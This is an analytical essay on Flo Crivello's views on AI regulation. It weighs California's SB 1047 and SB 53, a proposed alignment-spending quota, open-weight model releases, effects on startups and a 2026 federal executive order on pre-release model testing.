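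Laws written early rely on guesses about the technology, and those guesses are often wrong. Crivello thought GPT-5 would come out in the second half of 2024, but OpenAI released it in August 2025. A law can also outlive its purpose, which had been his complaint about airport security. These are good reasons not to write technical details into a statute, and they apply to SB 1047's $100 million threshold. They are weaker reasons not to make developers test for mass-casualty weapons, since that duty makes sense whatever the next model looks like.

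### A Manhattan project for alignment

Crivello's two alignment proposals, the government research program and the rule that companies spend as much on alignment as on training, went well beyond SB 1047. He suggested applying the rule to computing power too, with one FLOP used for alignment for every FLOP used for training.

SB 1047 set no such quota, so a company that met the bill's safety duties could have spent any amount on research. The matching rule would have been far more expensive. A company that spent $100 million training a model would have owed another $100 million for alignment, even if the model was harmless. That is ten times the bill's largest fine for a first violation. Alignment would have received half of the combined budget, compared with the fifth of its computing power that OpenAI had promised and, in Crivello's view, failed to deliver.

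The quota would be difficult to enforce, because much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it a better product. Training a chatbot to follow instructions is a kind of alignment, so a company could relabel what it already spends. It is also unclear how much the money would achieve. Crivello admitted that he did not know how much alignment research depends on spending and suspected it was "not very sensitive", but he wanted to try everything anyway. By the test in the example above, that is a weak case for the dollar rule. The FLOP rule has another benefit, which he did not mention. A company with a fixed supply of chips would have to cut its largest training run in half, so the rule would slow the race a little even if the research failed.

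Labenz said that outside researchers had learned a lot by studying Meta's Llama models, whose weights were open, and that they would lose this kind of access if the government program kept the most capable models on secure servers. Crivello replied that scientists on the original Manhattan Project had worked with classified secrets and "somehow it worked out". Labenz answered that it had worked out in the sense that they built the bomb. He also worried that a program meant to make AI safe would turn into one meant to beat China. Crivello agreed that politics would make things ugly but thought the situation was dire enough to justify accepting that.

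### Crivello's forecasts and the federal order of June 2026

Crivello's doubts that serious regulation could pass before an AI equivalent of 9/11 can now be checked against events.

Crivello was too pessimistic about legislators, who passed SB 1047 by large margins before Newsom vetoed it. The Future of Life Institute blamed the veto on "furious lobbying" by companies that wanted to set their own rules. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law. Day (2025) complained in *How California just got AI regulation all wrong* that it still regulates advanced models at the state level. California therefore got a binding law without a catastrophe prompting it. No matching rule or alignment program on the scale Crivello wanted has followed.

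Federal policy is a better test of the 9/11 forecast. On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, though no disaster had prompted it. CSIS attributes the order to Mythos itself, which had alarmed officials enough for the Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair to call an urgent meeting with leading financial executives.

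The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Using these tests avoids Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, that cost and computing power are poor measures of danger, but they cover only cyberattacks. The order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defenses. These are the kinds of institution most likely to fall behind in the way Crivello described.

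The order asks developers only for voluntary measures. Its text rules out using it to create a mandatory license, and CSIS doubted that it would change much, since the big companies were already sharing their models. Even so, it nearly failed. Trump had planned to sign a version with a 90-day window on 21 May but postponed it that day after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Musk had cautiously supported SB 1047 two years earlier. Trump said he did not want to hinder America's lead over China. Kahn also reported a Future of Life Institute poll in which 79 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release, so lobbying seems to have mattered more than public opinion.

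Some observers think the order is stricter in practice than on paper. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finished the detailed framework in August but did not release it. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system whose rules the public still could not read. If that is right, the United States has something close to serious regulation without a catastrophe, and Crivello's forecast was wrong, but if companies really can decline, his forecast has been correct so far at the federal level. Either way, he had not considered that a frightening demonstration might lead a government that hated regulation as much as he did to act.

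## Would regulation harm startups and open models?

Critics of SB 1047 argued that it would hurt startups, either directly through legal costs or indirectly because companies would release fewer models for them to build on. Crivello ran the kind of startup they had in mind. He said little about legal costs, and he wanted to restrict the release of models much more than the bill did.

### What startups stood to lose

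In a letter to Wiener on 2 August 2024, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect startups, since many had raised more than that to train models. Google has plenty of lawyers, while a startup spends most of its money on computing and has to hire outside counsel. The firm also called the bill's duties vague. At the time, the bill required "reasonable assurance" of safety and specified only that this did not mean certainty, and there were no standard tests a company could use to check whether it had done enough. The firm had invested in nearly 100 AI developers, so it had a stake in the outcome.

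In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, published in June, Midha (2024), a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, asked whether the $100 million threshold would include salaries, data, earlier training runs or the cost of a base model that someone else had built. The bill's final text counted only the cost of computing power.

Wiener (2024) had already answered many of these complaints in a July letter to Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. He wrote that the bill covered large labs, not startups, and that those labs had already promised the White House they would test their models. He added that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, large or small, under ordinary tort law. Y Combinator had warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener called this a scare tactic, because the charge would be perjury, which requires knowingly lying under oath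 and does not cover honest mistakes.

Andreessen Horowitz replied that executives would still have to swear to estimates of very uncertain risks, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable danger, making the documents less useful. The August amendments addressed this reasonable worry by dropping the perjury provision. The firm's answer on tort law was weaker. It said contracts between developers and users often block negligence claims for purely economic losses, but deaths from a biological weapon are not purely economic losses, and the victims would have no contract with the developer.

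Both sides also made some mistakes about the bill. Wiener said the attorney general could sue only if a catastrophe occurred, but the July text still allowed fines when nobody had been harmed. Andreessen Horowitz said at least three existing models exceeded the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but their developers had trained those models from scratch, and the threshold for that was more than three times higher. Midha predicted that better algorithms would bring many more models under the law. Better algorithms would do the opposite, because a model that needs less computing to reach the same ability is more likely to fall below the threshold.

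Much of the argument depended on what counts as a startup. A company that raised $150 million and spent $60 million on its largest training run would have had no developer duties for that model. A company that spent $120 million on one run might still call itself a startup, but the bill would probably have covered it. The complaint about lawyers is fair for that company, since an outside audit might cost it about as much as it costs Google. The bill could have slowed a few well-funded challengers to the biggest labs, but it would have left thousands of smaller companies alone.

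Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued in his comment on the *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto that if courts judge a company by what is reasonable, the safest legal strategy is to do what everyone else does. Nobody, he said, will then risk trying a better safety method. The final bill would have had courts compare a developer's protocol with those of similar developers, but also consider the protocol's quality.

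The indirect harm matters more for a company like Lindy. Engine (2024), a nonprofit that represents startups, accepted that the bill would initially cover only a handful of developers, but worried that it would discourage companies from training new models or releasing them openly, leaving startups with fewer suppliers and higher prices. Startups that use an open model avoid the most expensive part of the work and can spend their money on their own products. Andreessen Horowitz added that if the attorney general had a model shut down, every business that relied on it could suddenly lose access.

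Engine's argument holds despite the cost threshold, because a startup that is exempt from a law can still suffer if its suppliers are not. But the size of the effect is unknown, and none of the three organizations estimated in its letter how many models companies would decide not to build or release. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA, 2024) told Newsom that uncertainty, compliance costs and liability would drive investment out of California, but did not name any provision that would do so.

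### Would the rules protect incumbents?

Midha called SB 1047 "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. In The Cognitive Revolution's March 2023 debate, Troynikov had made a similar charge against the pause letter, saying that on the least charitable reading, the leading labs were citing safety to protect their position.

Crivello also opposed the pause, but he rejected this explanation. He pointed out that Yudkowsky was not a competitor and had been warning about AI for about 20 years. He added in a November 2023 episode of The Cognitive Revolution that OpenAI had been worried about AI risk since its founding, so any plan to capture regulators would have had to begin before there was an industry to regulate.

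That is a good answer to the charge of bad faith, but a rule proposed in good faith can still keep competitors out. The companies' positions on SB 1047 are better evidence. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, which would be strange if they expected it to protect them. This isn't conclusive, since a company may oppose a rule that costs it money even if its rivals would suffer more. Also, Anthropic, one of the few companies that could easily have afforded to comply, came to support the bill.

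Crivello does not appear to have answered the objection about startup costs directly. The closest he came was in June 2024, when Labenz asked on The Cognitive Revolution whether smaller model developers such as Reka and Adept would still matter. Crivello thought the field had already narrowed to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, with the French company Mistral close behind. He had once worried that OpenAI, as Lindy's only serious supplier, could take all his profit, but he no longer did because he could now use Gemini, Claude or Llama, and their developers "hate each other" and kept cutting their prices.

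This suggests a reply to the startup objection, though Crivello never made it. If the cost of training had already shut startups out of the frontier, SB 1047 could do them little further harm there. And if suppliers compete fiercely, they can't easily pass the cost of compliance on to companies like Lindy.

This reply is weak because the field had not settled. Two years later, Lindy was running on models from DeepSeek, which was not on Crivello's list. New suppliers can matter a lot to startups, as Engine said, so a law that discouraged those suppliers could seriously harm startups.

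By July 2026, Crivello had a complaint about incumbents' prices. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that the big labs subsidized their own subscriptions so heavily that companies building on their models struggled to compete. Lindy's latest product competed directly with one of Anthropic's. Such subsidies are a serious problem for a startup, and they arose without SB 1047.

### Crivello's case against open weights

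In June 2024, Labenz asked Crivello whether they should be chaining themselves to OpenAI's fence. Crivello said he would choose Meta's gate, because Meta was releasing the weights of its Llama models and he wanted companies to stop releasing weights altogether. He had said the same in November 2023, when he warned that if Llama 3 turned out to be as good as GPT-4, it would be too late to take it back.

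Crivello began by arguing that developers know little about their own models. His favorite example was Medprompt, a Microsoft paper on medical questions. The researchers spent a while working out a better way to prompt GPT-4. With no retraining for medicine, it then beat models that others had fine-tuned for medical use. Crivello compared a model to a dense jungle that takes years to explore. A company might release one that seems harmless, and six months later someone could discover how to turn it into an expert hacker.

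A developer can respond to such a discovery by blocking the prompt or withdrawing the model if it has kept the weights private, but not once people have downloaded them. Crivello thought civilization could already have doomed itself this way without knowing it.

Medprompt is weaker evidence than Crivello made it sound. GPT-4 could already answer medical questions, and the new prompt improved its answers without revealing an entirely unexpected skill. But the paper shows that a test can underestimate a model if the testers haven't found the best prompt. That is also a problem for SB 1047, which relied on developers' tests to decide whether a model was safe to release.

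Crivello then said that users can easily strip out a model's safeguards, and mentioned the "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Labenz had just told him about Chinese research that might make this harder. Fine-tuning repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model in whatever direction improves its answers. The researchers had built an image generator that made this direction very hard to detect when someone tried to teach it forbidden content. They wanted to make retraining the model harder than training one from scratch, but their method did not yet work on language models.

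He also thought open weights had almost no benefits to offset these risks. Nobody can read a model's weights to find its flaws the way people can read ordinary open-source code. Anyone who wanted to adapt a model could pay to fine-tune it on the developer's servers, as OpenAI then allowed.

That last substitute has become less dependable. In July 2026, Labenz said that OpenAI was retiring its fine-tuning service, if it had not already done so. A company can withdraw paid access at any time, but people who have downloaded a model's weights can keep using them.

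Labenz's main objection was the loss to outside safety researchers who had relied on Llama. Some behaviors appear only in fairly capable models, so researchers can't study them in something as old as GPT-2. Crivello drew a comparison with the Manhattan Project, in effect proposing that vetted researchers get access while the weights stay secret. Labenz could imagine approved academics working through secure servers, perhaps with cryptography, but he thought it would be hard to protect the weights and still let people develop new ways of inspecting and editing them. Vetting would probably favor researchers at well-known institutions over talented but unknown students.

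### What SB 1047 meant for open models

SB 1047 would have let developers publish a covered model's weights if they had tested the model and taken reasonable care. Wiener said he strongly supported open-source AI, and a June amendment reserved a seat for the open-source community on the board overseeing the new regulator.

Andreessen Horowitz was still concerned because it read the July text as requiring a shutdown switch for every unmodified copy of a covered model, including copies the developer no longer controlled. The final definition ruled out that requirement. The firm also feared that a proposed advisory committee would write guidelines for open models, and that courts would treat them as the standard of reasonable behavior even though they were not law.

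The critics still had a point about the most capable models. If a developer's tests showed that its model could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer could sell access and block dangerous requests. But anyone could remove those blocks if the weights were released, so reasonable care might have meant keeping the weights private. Labenz also read the bill as requiring a developer that couldn't rule out mass casualties to deploy its model with safeguards, "which would mean not open sourcing", but he thought the models of the time were safe enough to release.

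Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at Nvidia, predicted in his comment on the open letter that big companies would decide any release was too risky. Cole Roberts wrote that his healthcare AI startup, Tulip Trials, could not do its work without open models. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), from the AI lab Answer.AI, recommended holding people accountable for harmful uses instead. That would preserve open releases but would not address Crivello's worry that the harm may be irreversible by the time anyone is held accountable.

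Crivello's proposal would have ended all these releases, even those of models that had passed every test. He believed tests can miss dangerous abilities, in which case passing them is weak evidence that a model is safe. But the same reasoning would apply to a small model that nobody could plausibly use to hurt anyone, and he did not say where he would draw the line.

### Open models in 2026

About half an hour after calling for an end to open releases, Crivello named Llama as one of the models that freed Lindy from depending on OpenAI. Open weights keep prices down in a way that paid access does not, because any company with suitable computers can offer the same model for less. Crivello could have argued that Gemini and Claude were enough to free Lindy, or that Meta could sell access to Llama without giving away the weights, but neither option would keep prices down in this way.

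By July 2026, Lindy depended on open models far more than it had in 2024. Crivello said that anyone serious about building AI agents had to use them. He estimated that DeepSeek's cheapest model would cut a $50,000 bill to $1,000, even after accounting for less efficient reuse of earlier computation. The most capable open models no longer offered savings that large.

He had also softened his position on open models. He was now undecided about them, though he still thought they might increase existential risk, and he stressed that he wanted to ban Chinese models whether open or closed. He said some people who feared extinction had come to support open models because they took money from the leading labs and slowed them down. This reverses his 2024 argument, since an open release may put a dangerous tool in more hands but also delay the next, more dangerous one.

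Crivello put DeepSeek three to six months behind its American rivals. He compared it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Sonnet 5 was already out, and he said DeepSeek often needed more attempts to find something that worked.

Such a short gap supports Crivello's fear that dangerous abilities will soon be available to everyone, but it makes his remedy look less effective. If American companies stopped releasing weights, criminals could still download Chinese models such as DeepSeek's or Kimi K3, which also impressed Crivello. Banning Chinese models in the United States would not stop criminals from using them. Ending open releases would require China's cooperation, and Crivello said his time at Uber taught him how hard it is to win a legal case against a Chinese company.

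### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP. They must all publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million face the strictest rules and must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

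SB 53 also protects whistleblowers and revives the plan for CalCompute. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, written before Newsom signed the bill, suggested that SB 53 was more popular than SB 1047 because it was less severe and focused on transparency instead of liability. SB 53 does not require a shutdown switch or an outside audit, and it does not stop developers from releasing a model that their tests show to be dangerous. A company can therefore publish the weights of a frontier model if it also publishes the required documents.

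SB 53's revenue test partly meets an objection that Andreessen Horowitz continued to make after SB 1047. In the firm's *what counts as an ai startup*, Guido Appenzeller called a law with a fixed threshold a "time bomb", and Matt Perault argued for thresholds based on a company's impact and presence in the market, which revenue roughly measures. But SB 53 also kept the computing threshold, so a small company that trained a large enough model would still have to file reports.

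There is no known study of SB 53's effect on startups. A company like Lindy has no developer duties under the law, so any harm would have to come through its suppliers. Even if SB 53 turns out not to harm startups, that would not prove SB 1047 harmless, because SB 53 omits the provisions that worried startups most.

SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can check what it would have done. But Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, which builds open models, wrote in his comment on the veto letter that the company had already started moving its offices out of California in anticipation of the bill.
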